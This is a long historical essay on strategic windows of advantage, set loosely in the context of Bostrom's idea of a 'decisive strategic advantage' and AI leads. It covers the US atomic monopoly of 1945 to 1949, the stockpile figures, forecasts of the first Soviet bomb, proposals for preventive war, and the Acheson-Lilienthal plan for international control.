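# Temporary strategic advantages and how they were used, from the US atomic monopoly to AI that still depends on people

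## What a strategic window is and how to tell whether it was used

From 1945 until the Soviet Union built its own bomb in 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which summarizes a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes two ways it could have used this monopoly. It could have threatened the Soviet Union with a nuclear first strike and carried it out if necessary, or it could have set up a world authority to keep every other country from getting the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both supported a preventive nuclear war, Russell only at times. American diplomats proposed a version of the world authority at the United Nations in 1946. Neither idea was carried out. It is harder to say what, if anything, the United States did gain from its four-year monopoly.

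Those years are the best-known example of a *strategic window*, a period in which one side has an advantage over another and can expect it to shrink or end. The side with the advantage is the *holder*. From 1945 to 1949, the holder was the United States. Windows also occur in codebreaking, spaceflight and computer security. Writers on artificial intelligence, including Bostrom, return to the atomic case when they ask what someone might do with a short lead in AI.

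A *monopoly* is sole possession of a capability, while a *lead* is having more or better of something the other side also has. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb until 1949 and a lead in nuclear weapons for years after that. With a lead, the size of the gap usually matters more than who got there first. The think tank IAPS makes this point about artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Reaching superintelligence a week before China would not by itself give the United States supremacy, and China would probably keep its standing if its systems stayed nearly as good. But a small lead could widen fast if AI systems took over AI research.

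Bostrom calls the extreme case a *decisive strategic advantage*, one large enough to allow its holder complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may be much harder than destruction. One common example is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred men. A reader offered that example in an online discussion of Bostrom's book, opened by KatjaGrace (2014) in *Superintelligence 7*, and others objected that European diseases and large numbers of local rebels had helped the Spaniards win.

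The same readers disagreed about 1945. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and army, and most of its industry, in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities might only have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. The second argument is stronger, at least for the first year or so, when the United States had so few bombs that its atomic monopoly was not obviously a decisive strategic advantage.

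*Lock-in* means turning a temporary advantage into rules, institutions or physical changes that outlast it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Stalin would not accept the American proposal of 1946 because it limited Soviet sovereignty and might have locked in America's nuclear advantage, even for a short time.

### Ahead now, or behind soon

The word "window" in this sense dates from the 1970s. In *Causes of War* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguishes a *window of opportunity*, a fading chance to act from strength, from a *window of vulnerability*, a growing weakness in one's own defenses. A single window can be both if the holder expects to fall from dominance to helplessness.

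Japan's leaders believed they were in that position in 1941. Their opportunity came partly from Germany's conquest of France and the Netherlands, which left those countries' Asian colonies undefended, and partly from Japan's naval buildup, which had started in 1937, well before the American one. Japanese planners thought they had a chance of victory if their navy was at least half the size of the American navy. They put the ratio at 7 to 10 for late 1941 and expected it to fall to 5 to 10 in 1943 and 3 to 10 in 1944. Their vulnerability was oil, because Japan had two years' supply at most after the United States imposed an embargo in July 1941.

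Windows also differ in length, which limits what a holder can do. Van Evera finds that Germany had both a long and a short window in 1914. Russia had planned a military buildup that would run until 1917, so German leaders believed they had about three years in which they could still win, which was long enough to negotiate a treaty or find an ally. Once the armies began to mobilize, Germany could be ready a month sooner than Russia, but that advantage would last only weeks, leaving time for little except force.

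### Better now than later

A temporary advantage can lead a state to start a war. The state is stronger than its rival today but expects to lose that lead within a few years, after which it would have to fight on worse terms or give way to whatever the rival demands. If it thinks war is likely anyway, it concludes that fighting now is better.

A war begun on these grounds is a *preventive war*. Jack Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), distinguishes it from pre-emption, in which a government strikes because it believes an attack on it is imminent. A government that pre-empts does not want a war but thinks it has no choice, whereas one that acts preventively wants the war soon because it fears a worse one later. The rising side, by contrast, gains by avoiding conflict until the balance has changed.

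The two sides have trouble settling because the rising side cannot bind itself not to exploit its future strength. This is the *commitment problem*, which James Fearon and Robert Powell later put into formal models. The rising side may offer generous terms in return for being left alone, and mean them, but once it is stronger nobody can make it keep them. In September 1941, for example, General Hideki Tojo, soon to be Japan's prime minister, feared that the United States would use an agreement to build up its forces and then attack.

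The argument can fail at each step. A later war may never come. Levy notes that the United States overtook Britain at the end of the nineteenth century and the two did not fight. The decline may be temporary, as British leaders expected theirs to be when Germany gained on them in the mid-1930s. Or the change in strength may be real but make no military difference. Van Evera gives the example of two countries whose ratio of forces swings from 1:2 to 2:1. If an attacker can win with less than a two-to-one superiority, the country that was weaker could be conquered before the swing and can conquer the other after it, so the window is large. If an attacker needs three to one, neither country can conquer the other before or after the swing, so there is no window.

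A *misperceived window* is one that people believe in but that does not exist, or a real one that they fail to see. Van Evera thinks Germany's window in 1914 was not real. In his lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, he writes that windows are often perceived but rarely real. He bases this partly on how badly most preventive wars turned out for those who started them, but that evidence is limited because a government can have a real window and mishandle it.

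An unseen window is harder to document. Britain and France together outspent Germany on arms by about six to one in 1930 and two to one in 1933, and Germany did not pass them until 1935. Hitler spent those years assuring Europe that he wanted peace. In 1940 his propaganda minister, Goebbels, said that France should have attacked while Germany was weak, and that Germany had got "through the danger zone" by keeping its opponents guessing. Goebbels was boasting in a year of victories, so the spending figures are better evidence that the window existed.

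### Five questions for every case

Asking the same questions about each case makes it easier to compare advantages as outwardly different as a broken cipher and an atomic monopoly.

1. What was the advantage?
2. How long did the holder think it would last, and how long did it last?
3. What could the holder have done with it?
4. What did the holder do?
5. What remained afterward?

The second question has two parts because leaders plan around how long they expect the window to last. A government that expects twenty years and gets four may reasonably put off sensible measures. The fifth question is separate from the fourth because a routine administrative decision can still have effects decades later, when nothing remains of a burst of activity.

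### What counts as use

A state can use a strategic window without attacking. Levy lists other ways governments try to prevent a decline: covert action, more arms, new allies, containment of the rival and economic recovery at home. According to an article on Bismarck in Military Strategy Magazine, declining states in most historical cases took some such measure, such as buying weapons or conscripting soldiers. Force can also have a limited aim. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop a rival from crossing one particular threshold, which did not require conquest.

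A country can also use an advantage to bargain, and within a few years in the 1950s American officials considered using much the same advantage for war, pressure and a settlement. American defense spending rose from $13.1 billion a year in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954, and Van Evera, drawing on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, describes how officials' plans changed as the balance shifted. In 1950 and 1951, when they thought the country was weak, they planned only a mild response if the Soviet Union cut the roads to West Berlin. In 1952 they switched to plans for forcing the roads open, and for general war if Berlin itself was attacked. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered aloud to his secretary of state whether duty to future generations required starting a war at the best available moment, though he did not start one. Later in the decade two expert panels advised him to reach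 a settlement with the Soviets while the United States was still ahead.

The most ambitious deal of the atomic period was offered in 1946. *You need to know about the Baruch plan* describes a proposal for an international agency to take control of the world's uranium and thorium, from the mine onward. Once those controls were working, the United States would have given up its own bombs. In such a deal, the holder of an advantage trades it for a rule or an institution. A holder can also use its period of advantage to fix its own weak points before anyone else can exploit them.

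A holder may also keep its advantage in reserve. The Carnegie Endowment describes a growing sense among prominent American officials in 1946 that the United States could and should retain its atomic monopoly. Keeping an advantage in reserve may deter a rival or reassure an ally without producing any event that a historian could cite. But holders can also say they are keeping an advantage in reserve when they have no plan for it. The best way to tell the two apart is to look for evidence that someone with authority weighed the alternatives and chose to wait.

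*A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* describes a country that wastes a strategic window. The country, whose name is "American" spelled backwards, gains a powerful new technology, and a thinker there has a plan for using it. The government ignores the plan and finds no better one, and what follows looks just like bureaucratic inertia. The plan called for more war, and the narrator concedes that such a plan has to be a last resort and would probably have failed. Even if the plan was bad, the charge of waste holds because the government found no better way to use the technology.

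### Judging a path not taken

In 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a part of Germany that earlier treaties had closed to its army. Many argue that Britain and France should have fought him then instead of three years later. Levy reports Scott Silverstone's argument that British and French leaders rejected force partly because they feared that even a successful war would divide their publics and leave an unstable peace that few would accept as legitimate. Levy thinks this argument still needs testing, but it draws attention to what the leaders knew in 1936. They had to weigh a war they could picture against an unknown future, which was much harder than judging their choice with knowledge of what happened in 1939.

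Alternate history is not falsifiable, as one reader in KatjaGrace's discussion said of the atomic case, but we can still be careful about it. Van Evera suggests two checks for claims that a particular cause produced a war, and both also apply to missed chances. The first is whether other causes would have produced the same result anyway. The second is whether the effects would have lasted long enough to matter. If a French advance into the Rhineland in 1936 had left Germany able to rearm again within a few years, France might have gained little more than a delay.

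Hindsight can also make a lucky delay look like a missed opportunity. If Japan's leaders had not gone to war in the winter of 1941, they would have had every reason to think they had thrown away a unique chance. But their plan assumed a German victory in Europe, which looked much less certain by the spring of 1942. Van Evera thinks that if war had not begun by then, it might well never have begun.

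For these reasons, the cases that follow count only options that people proposed at the time or had the means to carry out. This excludes schemes that someone thought of decades later and that no one could have put into effect. A proposal without the means shows little more than that people saw an opening, while means without a proposal suggest that nobody was looking for one. The strongest candidates have both. Who made the proposal also matters, because a plan that had reached a president was closer to happening than one from a philosopher.

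A window counts as used if the holder turned part of the advantage into something it wanted and would have found harder to get later, whether by force, a bargain, an agreement, a repair, an institution or a deliberate reserve that had some effect. Calling a window wasted takes more evidence. At least one option has to pass the rule and to have looked worthwhile given what people knew then, and the holder has to have let the window close without gaining anything from it. Many cases fall in between, where the holder used one part of an advantage and let another lapse. Use does not guarantee success, since Japan used its 1941 window fully and still lost the war.

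## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949. For those four years and six weeks, no other country had the bomb. Whether the United States used that time well depends partly on how many bombs it had, which hardly anyone knew. In 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, asked in a speech whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others could have told him, as the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) recounts.

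### The size of the stockpile

In 1993, the government released its first continuous count of the stockpile for the years through 1961. The official column below comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993).

| Year | Official count | Explosive power in megatons | Older NRDC figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
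| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

Older reference tables often give higher numbers. The last column is from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. Its figures seem to differ from the official counts because they describe a different time of year. The official counts seem to be for the middle of the year, since the stockpile stood at about fifty in June 1948, while the NRDC figures are probably estimates for December. Each NRDC figure is the average of the official counts for that year and the next, rounded up, so the 110 for 1948 is halfway between 50 and 170. Six months made a large difference because the stockpile was tripling within a year. At the time of the Soviet test, the United States probably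 had between 170 and 200 bombs.

Within weeks of Japan's surrender, the Army Air Forces had calculated how many atomic bombs they wanted. Their study survives in the files of the War Department (1945), with a reply from General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. The planners listed 66 strategically important Soviet cities, 15 of which held most of the industry. They allowed up to three bombs for each of the 15, or 39 in all, and 204 for the full list. To each total they added ten bombs for enemy bases within reach of America and ten for cutting off battlefields, such as by hitting the Suez Canal, which brought the totals to 59 and 224. They assumed that the enemy would shoot down 35 percent of the bombers and that a quarter of the remaining bombs would miss by too much, leaving about 48 percent effective. Dividing the totals by 0.48 gave a minimum of 123 bombs and an optimum of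 466.

Groves called these numbers excessive, though he did not object to their purpose. He thought the planners had underrated the weapon, because a city can stop functioning long before every building is down. The totals depended heavily on that judgment. With one bomb per city, the optimum falls from 466 to about 180 by the same arithmetic. Robert Norris argues in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) that the size of the American arsenal was arbitrary throughout the Cold War, whatever officials told Congress. This first estimate fits his view.

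The air force did not get its minimum of 123 bombs until the monopoly was nearly over, some time between the middle of 1948 and the middle of 1949. The stockpile did not pass 466 until after the middle of 1951.

### Bombs in pieces

Even the small official numbers overstate what the United States could have dropped. In January 1947 a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the bomb program from the army, and on April 3 its chairman, David Lilienthal, brought President Truman a short report on its findings. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes the meeting. The report had a blank where the number of bombs belonged, and Lilienthal supplied the number aloud. Truman was visibly shocked. He then read that none of the bombs was assembled. The civilian teams who had done that work during the war had broken up, and the military had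 not finished training replacements. Twenty months after Hiroshima, the only person who could order an atomic attack does not seem to have known how few bombs the country had.

Production was in trouble too. Three reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, made all the plutonium. Their graphite had swollen under constant use, bending the tubes that held the uranium, and engineers feared that all three might fail within a few years. The army shut down the oldest in early 1946 to keep it in reserve and ran the other two at reduced power. The chemical plants that extracted the plutonium sent the leftover uranium into waste tanks, even though the commission was short of ore. Most of the well-known scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the bomb, left in 1945. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's wartime director, concluded in February 1947 that nobody had seriously explored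 new weapons in the previous seventeen months.

The bomb also needed aircraft and crews. Jacob Battle's *Atomic Cowboys* (2026), a student essay that draws on the standard histories, puts the number of bombers able to carry it at 22 in 1947. Strategic Air Command, which would have flown them, was at half strength. The bombers were B-29s, which could reach the main Soviet industrial centers only from bases in Europe or Asia. Air force leaders privately accepted that some targets were too far away for crews to return. The crews' target folders were often out of date or wrong. General Curtis LeMay took over the command in October 1948 and dismissed its senior officers, but he needed several years to make it effective.

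Secrecy made the planning worse. The Atomic Energy Commission guarded its figures so closely that the officers who wrote a 1947 war plan called Broiler had to guess how many bombs they would have. They assumed at least 100, but in June 1948 there were about 50.

### What an attack would have achieved

In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asked a committee to estimate the effect of an air offensive against the Soviet Union, assuming it went as planned. Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the air force led the committee, which had members from the army, navy and air force. In its May 1949 report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, the committee estimated that attacking seventy Soviet cities over about thirty days would kill as many as 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It did not expect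 the industrial loss to be permanent.

They did not expect bombing to make the Soviet Union surrender or to critically weaken the leadership's hold on the country. They thought it would confirm Soviet propaganda about foreign powers and make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight. They also expected that Soviet troops could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and would slow down only later, mainly for lack of fuel.

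Harmon's committee had instructions to assume that every bomb reached its target, whereas the air force's own planners in 1945 had expected about half to be wasted. The committee's estimate of the damage was therefore generous. It still found that the bomb could not win a war alone. But it called the bomb the only means of doing serious damage quickly, and thought that using it early in a war would bring very great advantages if other forces followed up at once. David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, finds that Soviet planners took much the same view. In 1950 both sides seem to have pictured an American atomic offensive that failed to defeat the Soviet Union, while Soviet armies pushed the Western powers out of Europe.

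### How long Americans thought it would last

American officials tried hard to predict when the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb, and nearly all of them predicted a date that was too late. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, collects their estimates.

| Who | When | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952 to 1955 |
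| Leslie Groves | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years, depending on effort | 1950 to 1965 |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if done in complete secrecy | 1960 to 1965 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950 to 1953 |

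The CIA's probable date for a Soviet bomb was almost four years late, although the agency made its forecast less than a year before the test. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come". Six years later, at a hearing on his security clearance, he called this a bad guess. Senator Arthur Vandenberg was one of the few whose estimates were too early. He wrote in December 1945 that Russia might need only two years, but within six months he had raised his estimate to five.

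Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to expect a Soviet bomb later, and so their estimates were worse. Groves had the most access of all. He knew that the Combined Development Trust, which he controlled, held 97 percent of the world's known uranium supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo. This second American monopoly was a closely guarded secret, and to anyone who knew about it, a quick Soviet bomb looked close to impossible. But the figure covered only known supply. Before the war uranium had few uses beyond yellow pigment, so hardly anyone had looked for it. Once governments began prospecting seriously, they found it was fairly plentiful.

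Groves also judged the problem as an engineer. He had built the Pentagon as well as the bomb plants, and he thought the main difficulty was the industry. Physicists such as Bethe, who had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and respected them, thought it was the physics, which they knew was not very hard. Groves was largely right about the obstacles. Gordin says the Soviet project was slowed most by the uranium shortage, the ruined heavy industry and the needs of civilians. But Groves did not account for Stalin's power to overcome these obstacles by starving the civilian economy, stripping factories from Eastern Europe and sending prospectors across Central Asia, all without having to answer to anyone. Groves also seems to have ignored Soviet espionage inside his own project, although he knew more about it than anyone else who made a forecast.

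So the physicists came closer partly by luck, because they gave little weight to real obstacles that Stalin overcame. The comparison also rests on a handful of people, and Bethe was an insider who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos. The better-supported lesson is that the forecasts were vague. Few forecasters said whether "having the bomb" meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable arsenal, and people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. The military services also had interests in the forecasts. The air force, which would deliver American bombs, preferred a short one, and the navy preferred a long one.

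The Soviet government, by contrast, underestimated how long it would need to build a bomb. According to Holloway, its first test came twenty months after the date it had set in 1946. If the project had kept to its schedule, the American monopoly would have ended in early 1948, when the United States had fewer than fifty bombs. It is unclear how much of the delay came from the uranium monopoly, but Gordin thinks it hampered the Soviet project significantly. If so, Groves's purchases in the Congo gave the United States some extra time, although they also led him to overestimate how much it had.

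### The bomb as a bargaining counter

Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with atomic attack. Holloway thinks Truman bombed Japan mainly to force a surrender, but Truman also believed the bomb would help him deal with Stalin. The first test came in September 1945, when the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in London to discuss the postwar settlement. The Americans hoped the Soviets would be more willing to compromise. According to Battle, Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, that if the stalling went on he would "pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket".

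Stalin had expected the United States to use the atomic bomb to extract concessions, and he reasoned that making any would look weak and invite more demands. He therefore took a harder line than he might have otherwise, a policy he described in a letter that December as "tenacity and steadfastness". Two weeks after Hiroshima, he had ordered a crash program to build a Soviet bomb. The American bomb did not have the effect in London that the United States had hoped for, and its use against Japan had given the Soviet Union a reason to end the monopoly as fast as it could. In 1946 the United States tried instead to trade the monopoly for international control, but failed.

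Holloway adds that the bomb made Stalin more cautious. That effect is harder to see because it would consist of things Stalin did not do, and the best place to look for it is Berlin. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western part of the city, and in July Truman sent B-29 bombers, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, to Europe. They were meant to signal that the United States would defend Western Europe with atomic weapons if necessary, although these particular aircraft had not been modified to carry atomic bombs.

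Holloway calls the bomber deployment the most overt use of the bomb in support of foreign policy in those years. It required little and left Truman free to decide later what to do. Stalin let the Western airlift supply Berlin and lifted the blockade in May 1949. The bombers may have helped keep him from going further, but the airlift was succeeding without them, and he had other reasons to avoid a war so soon after the last one. The case for the bomb's influence on the Americans themselves is stronger. It gave them the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe, most notably in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, when the Soviet army was far larger than theirs.

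### Calls for preventive war

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly more directly, by waging a preventive war. Gian Gentile, an army officer and historian, traces this idea through the armed forces in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000). It grew out of the theory of air power. If no defense could stop bombers in the air, a country would have to destroy them before they took off, and the side that struck first would gain an enormous advantage. In a secret memorandum to the navy's General Board, Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had helped evaluate the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, strongly advocated a preventive war with atomic weapons. General Orvil Anderson of the air force argued in a government report on the air war against Japan that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to destroy America, so attacking that force would count as self-defense.

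The proposal that got furthest came from the board that evaluated the Bikini tests, chaired by Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In December 1947 the board advised the country to revise its traditional idea of aggression, arguing that only offensive action could protect it against a surprise atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs forwarded the report to Truman, bracketed the paragraphs containing this advice for his careful consideration, and noted that the decision was political. In a covering letter, Defense Secretary James Forrestal described the proposal as a law that would define an "incipient attack" and require the president to order atomic retaliation to stop one.

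Gentile counts all this as preventive war, but some of it was closer to what Levy calls pre-emption. A president who bombs an airfield while enemy crews are loading their aircraft is acting pre-emptively. Anderson's definition counted building the force as an attack. By that definition, a half-finished Soviet reactor would be grounds for war, and the distinction between preventive war and pre-emption disappears.

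The best-known public calls by officials for preventive war came in 1950, about a year after the Soviet Union had ended the monopoly by getting the bomb. In August Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Shortly afterward Anderson, then head of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the air force chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, removed him from his post.

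Truman rejected preventive war outright. In his memoirs he wrote that war prevents nothing "except peace". Memoirs are weak evidence of what someone thought at the time, and Gentile warns that Truman described the late 1940s in the language of deterrence that came later. But his conduct fits the account, since he never adopted the policy and kept the decision to use the bomb for himself. Many Americans also strongly believed that their country should not strike first, so even supporters of preventive war often only hinted at it.

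American officials also had practical reasons not to start a preventive war. The case for such a war depends on believing that a later war is likely, and American planners did not expect the Soviet Union to seek one. In November 1948 the National Security Council, the president's senior advisers on foreign and defense policy, judged that a war would probably start from a miscalculation. An official who accepted the CIA's mistaken forecast of a first Soviet bomb in 1953 had no reason in 1948 to think time was running out. The military prospects were also poor. A president who ordered an attack in 1947 would have had perhaps a dozen unassembled bombs, and the Soviet Union would probably have responded by advancing across Western Europe.

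### Was the advantage decisive?

Readers of Bostrom's book have disagreed about whether the atomic monopoly gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage in 1945. The small number of bombs in the stockpile seems to show that it did not. However, there is good evidence that the stockpile was small because nobody chose to build it faster.

In *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (2025), Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, reconstructed how much bomb material the project had made. By the end of 1946, it had produced enough plutonium for about 43 bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki and enough enriched uranium for about 17 of the Hiroshima type. The material left after the war and tests was enough for more than 50 bombs, but the official count was between 9 and 13. The plutonium figures are approximate because Wellerstein read them from a barely legible graph,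 but the gap is much too large to be explained by that imprecision.

Better designs would have produced more bombs from the same material. In 1948 the United States tested bombs with mixed cores that probably used only 2 to 2.5 kilograms of plutonium each, plus a similar amount of uranium, instead of the 6.2 kilograms of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. With such cores, the plutonium left at the end of 1946 would have been enough for roughly 100 to 120 bombs, close to the air force's minimum. But the country lacked parts, trained people and a decision to go ahead. In early 1947 the commission was short of the devices that start the chain reaction, which a contractor was still making in temporary wartime buildings in Ohio. According to Norris, Cochran and Arkin, the first mass-produced bomb did not go into production until March 1949.

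Truman's budgets also suggest that his government did not see the monopoly as its one chance to reshape the world. In 1948 the armed services asked for $29 billion for the coming fiscal year, and he held them to about half that, partly because he feared that rearmament would provoke the Soviet Union. If his government had seen the monopoly that way, it would have spent more, kept the Los Alamos teams together, and started replacing the Hanford reactors in 1945.

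But the shortage was not entirely a choice. The reactors were failing, ore was scarce, and the new cores needed design work and tests before anyone could rely on them. Soldiers and scientists also wanted to go home, and a government that had just won a world war could not easily have told them to stay and prepare for another. A determined effort might have produced the 1949 stockpile a year or two earlier, with enough crews and aircraft to deliver it.

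This probably would not have been enough. Harmon and his colleagues assumed that every bomb would reach its target and still did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. They assessed only the first month of a war, however, and the United States might have done far more damage if it could have repeated the attack. But to dominate the Soviet Union, it would also have had to occupy the country, or at least send inspectors to every place where the Soviets might rebuild. It would have had to do this after killing millions of Soviet people, and probably while Soviet troops held much of Europe.

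The more limited aim of stopping the Soviet bomb looks more attainable, but the United States would have had to find the factories, and it had no agents inside the Soviet Union. It could have threatened to bomb cities unless Stalin opened his atomic program to inspection. His behavior in 1945 suggests that he would have refused, leaving Truman to carry out the threat or back down.

The monopoly therefore gave the United States an advantage, but probably not a decisive one, and a faster buildup probably would not have changed that. The strongest counterargument is that Stalin never faced a threat backed by hundreds of bombs, so his steadfastness against a handful is only limited evidence of how he would have responded to such a threat.

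### A wasting asset

The Soviet test ended the monopoly but left the American lead almost intact. According to Holloway, the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1, 1949, or for a third until December 28. The United States had more than 200 bombs by then and 841 by 1952.

Even with this lead, American officials were worried. They had not expected the monopoly to end so soon, and Truman ordered a study of what the Soviet test meant. The study, NSC 68, warned in April 1950 that the Soviet Union could be able to launch a surprise atomic attack on the United States by 1954 or 1955, and it called for a rapid buildup of every kind of force. Having several times as many bombs would matter less once Soviet bombers could destroy American cities.

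Trachtenberg used the phrase "wasting asset" in the title of his article on the years from 1949 to 1954. He argued that fear of the shifting balance seriously influenced American policy, and that talk of acting before the lead disappeared extended well beyond a few outspoken generals. He cited the hardening of the Berlin plans between 1950 and 1952 as one example.

His argument suggests that the period when the United States could have pressed an atomic advantage hardest probably began after its monopoly ended. In 1947 it had no atomic rival, but it had only 13 unassembled bombs and 22 aircraft to carry them. By the early 1950s the Soviet Union had the bomb too, but the United States had, for the first time, enough bombs to carry out the kind of attack its planners had imagined in 1945.

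For four years the United States could have used atomic weapons without fear of an atomic reply, but it did not. Holloway dates the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons to the end of the 1940s. That distinction outlasted the monopoly and soon limited what American presidents felt able to do. In March 1953, during the Korean War, President Eisenhower told his National Security Council that he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. The war ended that July without the use of atomic weapons.

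## The Baruch Plan and the attempt to trade the monopoly for international control

The United States could also try to trade its atomic monopoly while it still had one. Between 1944 and 1946, scientists and officials drew up a series of plans to put atomic weapons, and the materials and factories needed to make them, under an international agreement or organization, an arrangement then called *international control*. In June 1946 the United States formally offered to give up its bombs under such a plan, but the offer had failed by early 1947.

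### Proposals before there was a plan

The physicist Niels Bohr wanted negotiations to begin before the bomb existed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how he met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project. In a July memorandum, he warned of an arms race and called for a complete exchange of information and some guarantee of common security. He did not explain who would inspect whom, or what would happen to the factories and bombs. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly came away suspecting that he was a security risk. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

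In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, sent a memorandum to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. They thought that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not gain control of all the world's uranium. They proposed sharing the science with every country, keeping manufacturing and military details secret, and having an international organization carry out inspections.

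In the spring of 1945, the committee advising on the bomb heard the opposite case from James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. He wanted to press ahead alone and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable, according to OSTI, the Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. The committee tentatively decided to do both, keeping American superiority while seeking political agreements. It did not explain what the United States would do if an agreement required giving up that superiority.

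Stimson changed his mind more than once. In December 1944 he wanted something substantial in return for atomic information, such as a more liberal government in the Soviet Union. By September 1945, about to retire, he had given up on that and proposed a simple covenant under which the Soviets would not develop atomic weapons, and the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb. Some who heard him present it to the cabinet thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb itself.

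In November 1945 Bush wrote the first proposal with a sequence of steps. A United Nations agency would first spread basic science. Inspections would then begin while countries gradually exchanged information about raw materials and factories, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Byrnes, who by then had found that the bomb wasn't making the Soviets easier to deal with, took a modified version to a conference in Moscow in December. His department's draft allowed a later stage to begin before an earlier one was complete. Byrnes also left out key passages about the stages, which upset Truman, and had to restore them. At the conference, Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission to study how to control atomic energy.

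### How the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme would have worked

The United States now needed a proposal for the commission. In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, which gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, then head of a government power agency, chaired the group. Oppenheimer was the only physicist, and the other three were company executives. After seven weeks they produced the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which became the basis of the American offer.

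Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, unanimously rejected the most obvious form of control, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and let inspectors check. Most of the steps from the mine to the finished product are the same whether atomic fuel is meant for power or for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge the owner's intent. A single plant for separating uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would question people as well as read meters, and someone would have to keep track of where scientists worked. Few talented people would want the job. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the people they were inspecting, and might not recognize a factory that used a principle they didn't know.

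The consultants proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations take over the dangerous work from national governments. The Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, refineries, separation plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries could still operate small research reactors, produce radioactive isotopes and eventually build power stations, all with fuel leased from the Authority. International control looked manageable because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction.

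Ownership would also have made cheating easier to recognize. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any mine that a government ran for itself would be a violation, whatever the government intended to do with the ore. Barnard and colleagues called such a violation a danger signal. Under rules that let governments mine uranium for power stations, someone would have to follow the ore to find out whether it was being used for bombs. A bomb program would also need many prohibited operations, from mining to separation, and they thought no country could hide them all.

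A government might still seize the Authority's plants on its own territory, and the Authority would have no army to stop it. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one country seized those within its reach, the others could do the same. Baruch later estimated that a country that took over a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Even if the scheme had worked perfectly, several countries would have been about a year from a bomb, with warning of one another's intentions and a roughly equal start.

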